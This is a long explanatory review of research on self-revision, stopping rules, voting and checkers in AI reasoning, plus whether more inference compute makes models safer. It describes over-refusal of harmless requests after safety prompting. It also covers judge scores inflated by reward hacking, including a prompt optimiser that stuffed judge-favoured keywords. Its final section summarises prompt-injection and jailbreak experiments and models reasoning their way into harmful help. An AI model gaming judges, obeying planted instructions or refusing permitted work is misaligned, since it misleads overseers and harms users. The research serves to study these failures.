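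The result of 54 out of 56 is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gives the same answer every time, its choice will score the same as a random pick, however good its judgment is. The gain for Llama 2 70B may also be real but too small for the test to confirm. A fairer measure would use only questions for which the model had produced both right and wrong answers. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models were common.

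### Scores that rise while the text stays the same

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that when models misjudge their own work, they mostly overrate it, whereas an inaccurate but unbiased judge would err in both directions. The paper defines self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own text and the text's true score. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then revised their translations for ten rounds. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25.

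A Yoruba sentence in the test is about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's draft translation mentioned "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which gets the animal, its age and whether it still has diabetes wrong. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but left all three mistakes in place. A human rater scored the three versions −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0, which is a perfect score.

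Other translations followed the same pattern. One graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations per model before and after the ten rounds and found no measurable improvement. Yet GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 points to 14.6, and Google Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. An automatic measure that compares translations with human ones also showed no real gain. By another automatic measure, the revisions did become more fluent and easier to understand, which may make a wrong translation harder to spot.

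Part of the growth in self-bias would occur even with an impartial judge. The procedure keeps a revision only if the model scores it higher than the version before, so it favors scores that are too high by chance. Suppose the quality never changes and the model's scores are right on average, with a random error of about three points. After ten revisions, the highest of the 11 scores will be nearly five points too high. This effect can be strong. In Xu and colleagues' results, Llama 2 7B's self-bias was 8.75 points for a single translation, but 20.9 when the model picked the best of 32 independent translations by its own score, with no revision.

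But selection cannot explain why GPT-4 overrated its first drafts by eight points. Another experiment suggests that it favors its own style. GPT-4 and Gemini scored translations from a separate system too low. Each model then paraphrased the translations and scored its paraphrases more generously, although they were less accurate than the originals.

### Wrong drafts pull later attempts toward them

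A model may identify a draft as wrong and still repeat its mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution and write a new one. They used problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, with 16 attempts at each.

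| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |

Wrong drafts harmed the leading models of late 2025 much less than they harmed smaller open ones. GPT-5's score fell by about six points here but rose by one on the same tournament's 2024 problems.

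Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, to study what models took from a draft. They represented each attempt as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Attempts made after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than fresh attempts were. Accuracy also fell, although staying close to a draft can make sense when the draft is nearly right.

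Telling the models that the draft was wrong still left their accuracy well below that of fresh attempts on most tests. Some models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, partly or fully recovered when they worked out for themselves that the draft was wrong. The smaller gpt-oss model did not, even when it had just written that the draft was wrong.

In a real revision loop the draft is sometimes right, and then a pull toward it helps. Whether accuracy falls depends on which pull is stronger. With the figures in the table, gpt-oss-20b would have to keep about 86% of its right answers just to stay at 58.6%, because it would repair only 20.5% of its wrong ones. (This is only a rough guide, since the wrong drafts in the experiment came from a pool of strong open models, and a model's own mistakes may affect it differently.)

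Cheng and colleagues also had gpt-oss-20b answer once without a draft and then repeatedly revise its latest answer. Averaged over 16 runs, its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew. This is good evidence that revision can make answers worse even when a model reasons at length in every round. But they chose one of the models that wrong drafts had harmed most, so the decline is not typical of all 11 models.

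### Open-ended answers and multiple choice

A model that writes its answer freely can go wrong in more ways than one that picks from a list. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats on the same two sets of questions. One set was about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and the other consisted of factual questions that tend to attract false answers. Six models revised their answers for five rounds and could see all their previous answers.

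Models often changed their open-ended answers. In the first rounds, many of the changes corrected mistakes, but later a growing number replaced right answers with wrong ones. Models rarely changed their multiple-choice answers, whether right or wrong. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the late losses to semantic drift, in which each rewrite moves the answer a little further from the question.

That is plausible, but they inferred the drift from changes in correctness and did not measure meaning. Grading errors may also have produced some of the changes. Multiple-choice answers can be graded by comparing letters, but other language models graded the open-ended ones. If a grader is wrong 10% of the time at random, an answer that keeps its meaning through a rewrite will still appear to switch between right and wrong 18% of the time. Despite the switching, most accuracy curves were nearly flat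 after about the first round, so gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

A fixed list of options does not always keep answers stable either. One round of revision halved GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. In one case, it correctly answered that a fencing thrust with a sharp sword causes a puncture wound. When told to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that swords in fencing matches are usually blunt and changed the answer to "competition". Huang and colleagues suggest that a model prompted to look for an alternative may switch because the wrong options often seem relevant. Rahmani and colleagues only asked the models to review their previous responses, and this gentler wording may explain much of the stability they found.

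### Revising against a judge's score

When a writer revises a text to get a higher score from a judge, the changes that raise the score can make the text worse. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improve 23 college application essays for five rounds. The same model acted as judge and author under different prompts. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested changes. Three human raters scored each version using the same criteria, without seeing the other versions.

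The GPT-3.5 judge and the human raters roughly agreed about the original essays. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled, then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising again by the later rounds.

In one published example, a student describes learning to lead a speech team. The original essay ends with a joke, "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" After the joke, GPT-3.5's second revision added two sentences about building trust and inspiring others, and the judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. The third revision was identical to the second, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7. Changes of one or two points in a single essay's score therefore mean very little. The overall gap is more convincing because it comes from many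 essays.

The inflated scores seem to come from the shared conversation rather than from how the model rates essays in general. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, shown one essay at a time and no history, gave scores similar to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores was also clear when the judge and the author were shown the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one was shown more than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both to misinterpret the criteria in the same way. The comparison is not conclusive, because each arrangement used only 23 essays and could have missed a real gap.

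A fresh judge can still overrate an answer. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, the models saw only the latest round and still overrated their work. To judge a translation from Yoruba, a model needs to know Yoruba well, and if it misread the sentence while translating, it will probably misread it again while scoring.

Newer experiments show the same problem when a judge's scores guide changes to a prompt or to the model itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's scores. The system made every explanation begin with a fixed passage full of keywords the judge favored, which raised the scores but added nothing to the explanations. The judge was also less reliable than it first appeared, matching human labels 80% of the time on the small set of cases used to tune it but only 51.9% of the time on the full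 set.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K questions. The model's approval rate for its answers rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control where the model was instead rewarded for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the approval rate hardly changed. This is strong evidence that training on its own verdicts caused the rise in approval. Revision doesn't change the model's weights, though, so a few rounds of it would probably have a smaller effect.

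### Methods that lose fewer right answers

Revision works much better when the comments contain information the writer lacks. Xu and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with a feedback model that could see a human translation. It told GPT-4 where each error was, what kind it was and how serious, but not how to correct it. On the sentence about the mice, the human rater's score improved from −11 to −2 and then −1, and translations by all three models tested improved over the rounds. (Anyone who already has a human translation hardly needs GPT-4's, so this shows what good feedback can do rather than a practical method.)

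*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports gains without outside feedback. In its method, Self-Thought, the model writes a general description of the problem, including its type, variables and constraints, instead of criticizing its draft. It then uses that description to write a new solution. The table shows the results of one round on the Game of 24, with changes as a share of all puzzles.

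| Model and method | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Self-Refine | 38.8% | 25.5% | 11.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, Self-Thought | 38.8% | 87.8% | 51.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Refine | 84.7% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Thought | 84.7% | 85.7% | 12.2% | 11.2% |

GPT-4o mini improved by a very large amount. R1 started from a much higher level, and with it Self-Thought lost almost as many right answers as it gained. Accuracy generally kept rising over further rounds, but the gains shrank after two or three.

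It is less clear that the method corrects drafts. A good description of the problem might help as much even if the model never saw its first answer, just as a clearer first prompt accounted for some of Self-Refine's gains. Wan and colleagues tried several variations, including having the model describe the problem and answer it in one go, which did worse. A more direct test would give the model the finished description without the draft.

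They also tested three existing systems trained to correct themselves. S²R uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to check and revise its work. STaSC trains small models on their own corrections, and SuperCorrect combines training in self-correction with solution templates. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, cover five rounds on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Distil-Thought is a version of Self-Thought in which a small model uses a description written by a larger one.

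| Method | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCorrect | 7 | 1 | +6 |
| S²R | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| STaSC | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Self-Thought | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Distil-Thought | 16 | 10 | +6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that their methods clearly beat the trained systems, and they describe SuperCorrect as flat. But by these counts, SuperCorrect gained as much as Distil-Thought and lost only one right answer. The counts are too small to rank the methods, and the systems started at different accuracies. The counts do show that a trained model can keep nearly all its right answers through five revisions, and that training for self-correction does not guarantee this.

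Training can also make a model too ready to discard its draft. Cheng and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on 80,000 examples to start over when it judged a draft wrong and to reuse the answer when it judged the draft right. On ten AIME problems from 2024, its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% with no draft. On the 2025 problems, it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. When given a right draft, the trained model did noticeably worse than before. In a revision loop, where drafts can be right or wrong, that loss could cancel much of the gain.

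### Finished drafts and unfinished traces

Reasoning models also go back over their work within a single trace, but this differs from revising a finished draft. In a revision round, the model is prompted to look again whether or not it has a reason to. Within a trace, it normally decides when to go back, and it can drop a bad idea after two lines, before it has reached an answer. Training that rewards correct final answers also gives it practice in backtracking when that helps. The losses that Huang and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no such training, are therefore poor evidence about backtracking in today's reasoning models.

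Inserting "Wait" when a model is about to answer is more like a round of revision. Like the prompt in the yogurt example, it suggests that the model may have made a mistake.

In both settings, failed attempts stay in the context. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an abandoned idea in a long trace could pull later reasoning toward it, as a wrong draft does, but they leave this to future work. All 11 models in their experiments could reason at length and backtrack before answering, yet most still did worse after reading a wrong solution, so the ability to backtrack doesn't reliably protect a model from a bad draft.

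## Stopping rules, parallel answers, outside checks and training

Extra steps sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one, and stopping sooner can prevent this. It works very well when the answer key is used to decide when to stop, but most stopping rules that don't use the key lower accuracy, though they save tokens.

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten stopping rules on five open models. They recorded one full reasoning trace per question and replayed it for every rule, so that all ten worked from the same text. For reference, they cut each trace off at several fixed budgets and used the answer key to find the smallest budget that gave a right answer. The table shows accuracy on mathematics and science questions with this ideal budget, with full reasoning, and with three of the rules. DEER stops when the model is confident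 in its answer, Answer Convergence when successive answers agree, and Thought Calibration when a trained predictor indicates that the model has reasoned enough.

| Model | Ideal budget | Full reasoning | DEER | Answer Convergence | Thought Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 70.1% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% | 49.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.4% | 82.4% | 77.3% | 74.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.5% | 80.2% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 30.8% |
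| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.1% | 82.1% | 74.0% | 72.1% | 51.9% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 74.9% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 55.3% |

All three rules did worse than full reasoning with every model. The experiments also covered programming and factual questions. Across all three kinds of task, the ideal budget beat full reasoning by 2.8 to 19 points, while the largest gain from any stopping rule was 2.5 points.

As in the prefix test, some of the ideal budget's advantage is luck. The 19-point gain, for example, came from two factual tests, one of which has only yes-or-no questions.

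To look for real losses in accuracy, the researchers cut a sample of traces at random points and drew eight answers at each cut. Accuracy generally rose with more reasoning. But within individual traces, the average fall from an earlier cut to a later one was about 1.2 percentage points larger than sampling noise would produce. So models sometimes lose a right answer by reasoning further, but the effect is small on average. In the two models for which the researchers break down the failures, most stopping rules failed mainly by stopping too early.

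### Agreement, confidence and learned predictors

Many systems decide when to stop by periodically interrupting the trace to ask for a provisional answer. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, did this while Qwen3-32B worked on a problem that asks how old Allen will be in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The right answer is 109, and the full trace took 1,060 tokens.

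| Tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The early answer, 99, is Allen's age now. A rule that stops when two successive answers agree would return 99 after 128 tokens. Requiring three matching answers would return 109, but only after 1,024 tokens, when stopping would save almost no further tokens.

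Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) found the same dilemma on a larger scale in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They tested 3,520 versions of the agreement rule on competition mathematics, varying how often they asked for an answer, how many recent answers they compared and what share had to match. Every version that saved 10% of the tokens lost more than one point of accuracy. The smallest loss was 2.7 points for a 10% saving and 11.8 points for a 30% saving.

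Agreement between successive answers from one trace is a poor signal because the answers share most of their reasoning and so are not independent. Early in a trace, the model may also give little more than a placeholder because the prompt requires an answer. When Mo and colleagues reworded the request at the same point in a trace, the answer changed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third.

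Using the model's confidence to decide when to stop worked much better on the same problems. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. It used 28.2% fewer tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy, while a stricter threshold used 20.8% fewer tokens with no loss. On two other models, DEER used 32.4% and 26.7% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by less than a point.

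DEER did much worse in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, possibly because they used newer models, a wider range of questions and DEER's default settings, whereas Mo and colleagues tried 14 thresholds. Confident answers can be wrong. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, averaged over 25 combinations of model and test, the first answer to exceed a confidence score of 0.95 was wrong 44% of the time, and the first answer to appear three times in a row was wrong 64% of the time. Stopping at these wrong answers would not always have done harm, since the model might have got some of the questions wrong anyway.

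LearnStop, a learned predictor built by Dong and colleagues, uses confidence, agreement, the number of tokens so far and the frequency of words such as "wait" to estimate whether stopping is safe. They trained it on a few hundred questions with known answers from the same task, then used a statistical test to limit the questions lost by stopping early to 5% of the total. On GSM8K, LearnStop saved 50.6% of Qwen3-32B's tokens but lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 93.9%, nearly doubling the number of wrong answers.

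Cutting every trace at the same length is a surprisingly strong alternative. Under the same 5% limit, it saved 33.6% on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it saved 33.4% with the same model, while LearnStop saved 19.2%. The model gets about 18% of those questions wrong even with full reasoning, and cutting the traces for those wrong answers short doesn't reduce accuracy. Rules also transfer poorly between tasks. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule on one task and used it on another, it exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases.

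These stopping rules mainly save tokens and do little to prevent harmful overthinking. One of the agreement rules that Mo and colleagues tested required 12 matching answers and saved 32% of the tokens. In 216 cases, it returned an answer that the model would later have changed. Stopping early kept the model from correcting a wrong answer in 155 of those cases and preserved a right answer that the model would have lost in only 16.

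### How voting can help and hurt

Independent answers do not share a trace, so one bad start cannot spoil them all. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability p. The chance that a majority of three independent answers is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If p is 60%, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If p is 40%, as in the earlier voting example, it is right 35.2% of the time. With more votes, the 64.8% rises toward 100% and the 35.2% falls toward zero.

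A test usually contains both kinds of question. In the invented example below, the model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half.

| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 42.5% | 66.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 37.9% | 67.9% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 30.6% | 65.3% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 57.8% |

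As with repeated revision, the two opposing trends cause accuracy on the whole test to peak, here at nine votes, and eventually drop below that of a single answer.

The 50% threshold applies only when there are two candidate answers. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers split evenly among three alternatives, each alternative gets 20%. The right answer is then the most common, so more votes help.

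The number of answers per question that works best for a whole test can be far more than most of its questions need. Wang and colleagues call this overscaling. They tested four models on seven datasets, with up to 128 answers per question and three ways of choosing among the answers. In nearly all of the 84 combinations, the average question needed less than half as many answers as the best number for the dataset. That number was high because accuracy kept rising on a small group of questions.

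Most of this is wasted computation rather than lost accuracy. If a model always or never gets a question right, answers after the first change nothing. The problem was about as severe with an ideal selector, which picks a right answer whenever there is one, so extra answers cannot lower accuracy. To reduce the waste, Wang and colleagues trained a predictor that uses the model's internal state to set the number of answers before the model starts writing. It cut time and memory by more than half and changed accuracy by less than 2%.

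### Reliable and unreliable checkers

The ideal selector is a perfect checker. It keeps every right answer, so the keep rate in the equation for repeated revision becomes 1. Accuracy then cannot fall, and it climbs toward 100% as long as the model has some chance of repairing each wrong answer.

Proof assistants come close to this in mathematics. When a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Some solutions took up to three days. In 2012, a team led by the mathematician Georges Gonthier had used a similar language, Coq, to finish a much longer computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a major result in algebra.

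AlphaProof's longest searches ran for far longer than a typical reasoning trace and ended in correct proofs. In such a system, the checker rejects bad arguments for an intermediate result, however many the system tries. Once an argument passes, the rest of the proof can rely on it. A long run of steps therefore need not accumulate errors if each result has to pass a reliable check before later steps build on it.

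Even with a reliable checker, AlphaProof did not solve the competition's two combinatorics problems. A proof checker also does not verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people still have to read the statement and its definitions.

Most checkers are less reliable. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, and model judges can overrate bad answers, as they did with the translations and essays. Taking more samples then produces more wrong answers that the checker overrates. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a checker gives every right answer 8 points out of 10 and nearly every wrong one 5. One wrong answer in 100 gets 10 because of a flaw in the checker. The system returns the answer with the highest score.

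| Answers sampled | Perfect checker | Flawed checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 72.6% |
| 256 | 100.0% | 27.7% |

With few answers, the flawed checker is nearly as good as the perfect one, because a right answer usually appears before a wrong one that gets 10 points. With 256 answers, at least one such wrong answer has probably appeared, and it outscores every right answer. Testing this system with only eight answers would not reveal the problem.

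The experiments by Wang and colleagues may include a real case. They used a reward model, which scores answers, to choose among Qwen2.5-7B's answers to problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. They tested up to 128 answers, but their figures imply that accuracy was highest with 29 or fewer. The set of problems is small, so a nearly flat curve could have peaked there by chance. But five of the 84 combinations did not show overscaling, and all five used the reward model.

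False passes are most dangerous on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker passes 1 in 100 wrong answers, about 10 of every 11 answers that pass are wrong. A longer search makes a pass more likely, but an answer that passes is still just as likely to be wrong.

### Training that changes the curve

Training can make reasoning improve a model's answers where it previously made them worse. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Its accuracy dropped sharply as its reasoning got longer. When asked who was speaking in one recording, it correctly identified the voice as male but missed the option "man" and chose "robot".

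The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Most of the reward was for right answers. They also rewarded the reasoning itself, using process rewards that favored short reasoning that shared words with the question and the answer and contained phrases such as "therefore" and "compared to". The table shows accuracy on 1,000 questions. The second row is for an existing model whose training rewarded only right answers and the correct output format.

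| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.6% | 65.2% |
| Trained without process rewards | 74.5% | 74.6% |
| Trained with process rewards | 73.7% | 77.1% |

Longer reasoning no longer hurt either trained model, so process rewards were not necessary to prevent the decline. They do seem to have made reasoning useful, since the model trained with them gained 3.4 points from it, while the one trained without them gained almost nothing. Without process rewards, the model's reasoning could still contradict its answer, as when it counted three rings of a telephone and then answered two.

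The traces in this experiment were very short, with limits of up to 250 tokens and accuracy peaking at about 35 to 40, so the result may not apply to traces of many thousands of tokens. Fan and colleagues also picked the best length using the test questions themselves, which slightly inflates the scores. The process rewards were calculated by counting words rather than checking the logic, so it is unclear how much the reasoning itself improved.

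Other researchers have trained models to stop sooner. In *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025), the model answers each practice question eight times, and the shortest right answer sets the target length. With the settings used for the larger of the two models, each answer earns

reward = 2 × correct − 0.001 × |length − target length|

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On 30 AIME problems, this model's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 53.3%, a gain of five problems, while the average length fell from 11,382 tokens to 5,288. On a set of Olympiad problems, accuracy slipped from 52.0% to 50.7%, and the length fell from 7,762 tokens to 3,410. Part of the AIME gain may come from the 16,000-token limit in these tests, which the original model was more likely to hit.

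The reward gives −1 to a right answer that is 3,000 tokens longer than the target, but 0 to a wrong answer of exactly the target length. Training could therefore discourage longer reasoning on questions that usually need it but that the model occasionally gets right with a short, lucky answer.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that reasoning models have a good internal signal for when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides it. Their search method extends several partial reasoning traces in parallel and keeps those with the highest average token probability. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model got 92% right with this search, against 84% with ordinary sampling, and its reasoning shrank from 3,126 tokens to 2,213. But the search also discards traces, so the gain may come from dropping bad starts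 rather than from stopping at the right moment. It also uses more compute than the length of the surviving trace suggests.

To avoid that extra computation, the researchers included traces from a similar search among the model's practice answers, two in every eight, so that it would learn to write them directly. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 93% on MATH-500, up from 91.6%, and used 2,141 tokens instead of 3,871. With Qwen3-8B, training cut the average output length on AIME 2025 from 18,342 tokens to 9,183 without reducing accuracy.

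Shorter traces with the same accuracy are a clear gain in efficiency, but they don't show whether longer reasoning would still hurt the trained models. Researchers would have to force these models past their new stopping points, as in the "Wait" experiments, and see whether accuracy still falls.

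## Does more inference compute make a model safer?

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a way of using reasoning to make models safer. OpenAI trained its o-series models on the text of its safety rules and taught them to reason about those rules before answering. If a model can recall the relevant rule and work out how it applies, more time to do so should make its conduct safer. That conclusion depends on four premises:

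1. More reasoning makes answers more accurate.
2. Safe conduct mainly requires applying known rules accurately.
3. Harmful inputs do not gain from the extra reasoning.
4. A result at one budget holds at others.

More reasoning usually makes answers more accurate up to a point, but it can also make them less accurate, as when irrelevant percentages led Claude Opus 4 to miscount two games. Even a model that keeps getting more accurate won't necessarily get safer, because accuracy helps only if the other conditions on the list also hold.

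### OpenAI's robustness experiments

The best evidence for the argument came a month later. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps a model resist attacks, which are inputs designed to make it misbehave. They varied the amount of reasoning done by o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, without training the models against these attacks or warning them about them.

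In most of the experiments, the right behavior was unambiguous. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker had filled with text meant to produce a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a certain word. For an attack of a given strength, the success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned more.

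Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Share of prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
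| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but levels 2 to 4 hardly differed. When the researchers reused prompts from other levels, the results for adjacent levels among the top three differed by only one prompt in 80. Some of the fall from 36% to 19% may also come from the test's design. The prompts reused at the lowest level had all worked at a higher one, while those reused at the highest level had all come from lower ones. If beating a higher level takes a better prompt, the lowest level was tested with the strongest prompts.

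Doubling the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack does not stop a determined attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the averages in the table would imply a chance of about 9% at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. An attacker who tried 50 times would then succeed at least once 99% of the time at the lowest level and 90% at the highest.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues also made smaller open models such as Qwen3 more robust by forcing them to reason for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute helps most in models that are already robust. It suggests this is because a model can apply its safety instructions to an attack only if the parts of the attack resemble its training data. If so, inference compute works better as an addition to safety training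 than as a substitute for it.

### Clear rules and unclear ones

Zaremba and colleagues say that to respond safely, a model needs adequate written rules, and it has to know those rules, apply them to unfamiliar cases, and tell instructions apart from other text. They say their experiments show a benefit from more inference compute only for applying the rules.

Extra reasoning did little when the rules left room for interpretation. In one experiment, another AI model tried to get useful information out of o1 by rewriting forbidden requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers suggest that the rewritten requests no longer showed harmful intent, so o1 may not have broken OpenAI's rules by answering them, even though the grader counted the answers as harmful. This is plausible, since much information has both harmless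 and harmful uses. If they are right, more reasoning cannot solve the problem, because a model that applies its rules perfectly will still give out whatever those rules allow.

Reasoning can help a lot when the rule is clear and the hard part is seeing that it applies. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test in which the model must combine separate pieces of information to recognize a harmful aim. With the shortest prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium effort, but high effort raised it only to 92%. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the gain was larger when connecting the pieces took more reasoning.

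Most decisions to refuse a request seem to need much less reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The classifier used the model's internal state at the first token of its trace, before it had written any visible reasoning. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier told them apart 84% to 95% of the time.

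Ri and colleagues also cut traces after the first fifth and sampled eight final responses from each cut. The responses from each cut agreed at least as much as they would if about 95% of them had the same outcome. The researchers conclude that the rest of the trace mostly rationalizes a decision already made. But the responses would also agree if the first fifth of the trace had determined the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also reports that outcomes vary much less when the trace is fixed, and takes this as evidence that the reasoning influences the decision. Both interpretations could be partly right. The classifier was often wrong, so some decisions may depend on which trace the model happens to write.

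Ri and colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing the same models with and without reasoning. They sampled 32 responses per prompt in each mode, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Between 70% and 97% of the prompts had the same majority outcome in both modes. Reasoning made three of the models more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made gpt-oss-20b less likely to answer either. Larger reasoning budgets also tended to increase compliance with both kinds of request in most models. The extra reasoning changed how often the models complied but did not make them better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

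Prompting a model to think about safety can instead make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. One method interrupts the reasoning trace up to three times to ask whether the request is harmful. It cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 32.5%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 44.9%. The researchers chose difficult prompts, so these rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that models rarely weigh both sides of a request. Their traces either stay safe throughout, like a "rubber-stamp", or turn harmful and do not recover.

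These open models are much smaller than today's leading models, and refusal is only one part of safety. Still, the results are good evidence that a longer trace does not by itself improve a model's judgment about what to refuse.

### When extra reasoning helps the attacker

Carrying out an attacker's instructions can take some reasoning. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, the attack was meant to make the model multiply the right answer by seven. The attack failed when the model reasoned very little, probably because the model could not carry out the instructions. With more reasoning, the attack's success rate rose, then eventually fell toward zero. Whether reasoning appears to make the model more or less safe therefore depends on the range of reasoning budgets tested.

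An attacker can also change how long a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found that some inputs made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to mislead, although o1-preview was much more resistant. A high effort setting therefore does not guarantee that a model will reason at length during an attack. Operators can at least watch for unusually short reasoning traces.

Reasoning can also lead a model to override its safety training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after further training on harmless material such as mathematics or code, reasoning models reasoned their way into helping with harmful requests. One of them was a successor to s1, the model in which Muennighoff and colleagues inserted "Wait". A small amount of training in reasoning about safety greatly reduced the problem, so it is probably a gap in training rather than an unavoidable result of reasoning.

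A long reasoning trace is a further risk if outsiders can see it. Wu and colleagues found that when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, robustness consistently fell as it got longer. A model may consider harmful details before giving a safe answer, and a longer trace has more room for them. If each 1,000 tokens independently had a 1% chance of containing something harmful, a 16,000-token trace would have about a 15% chance.

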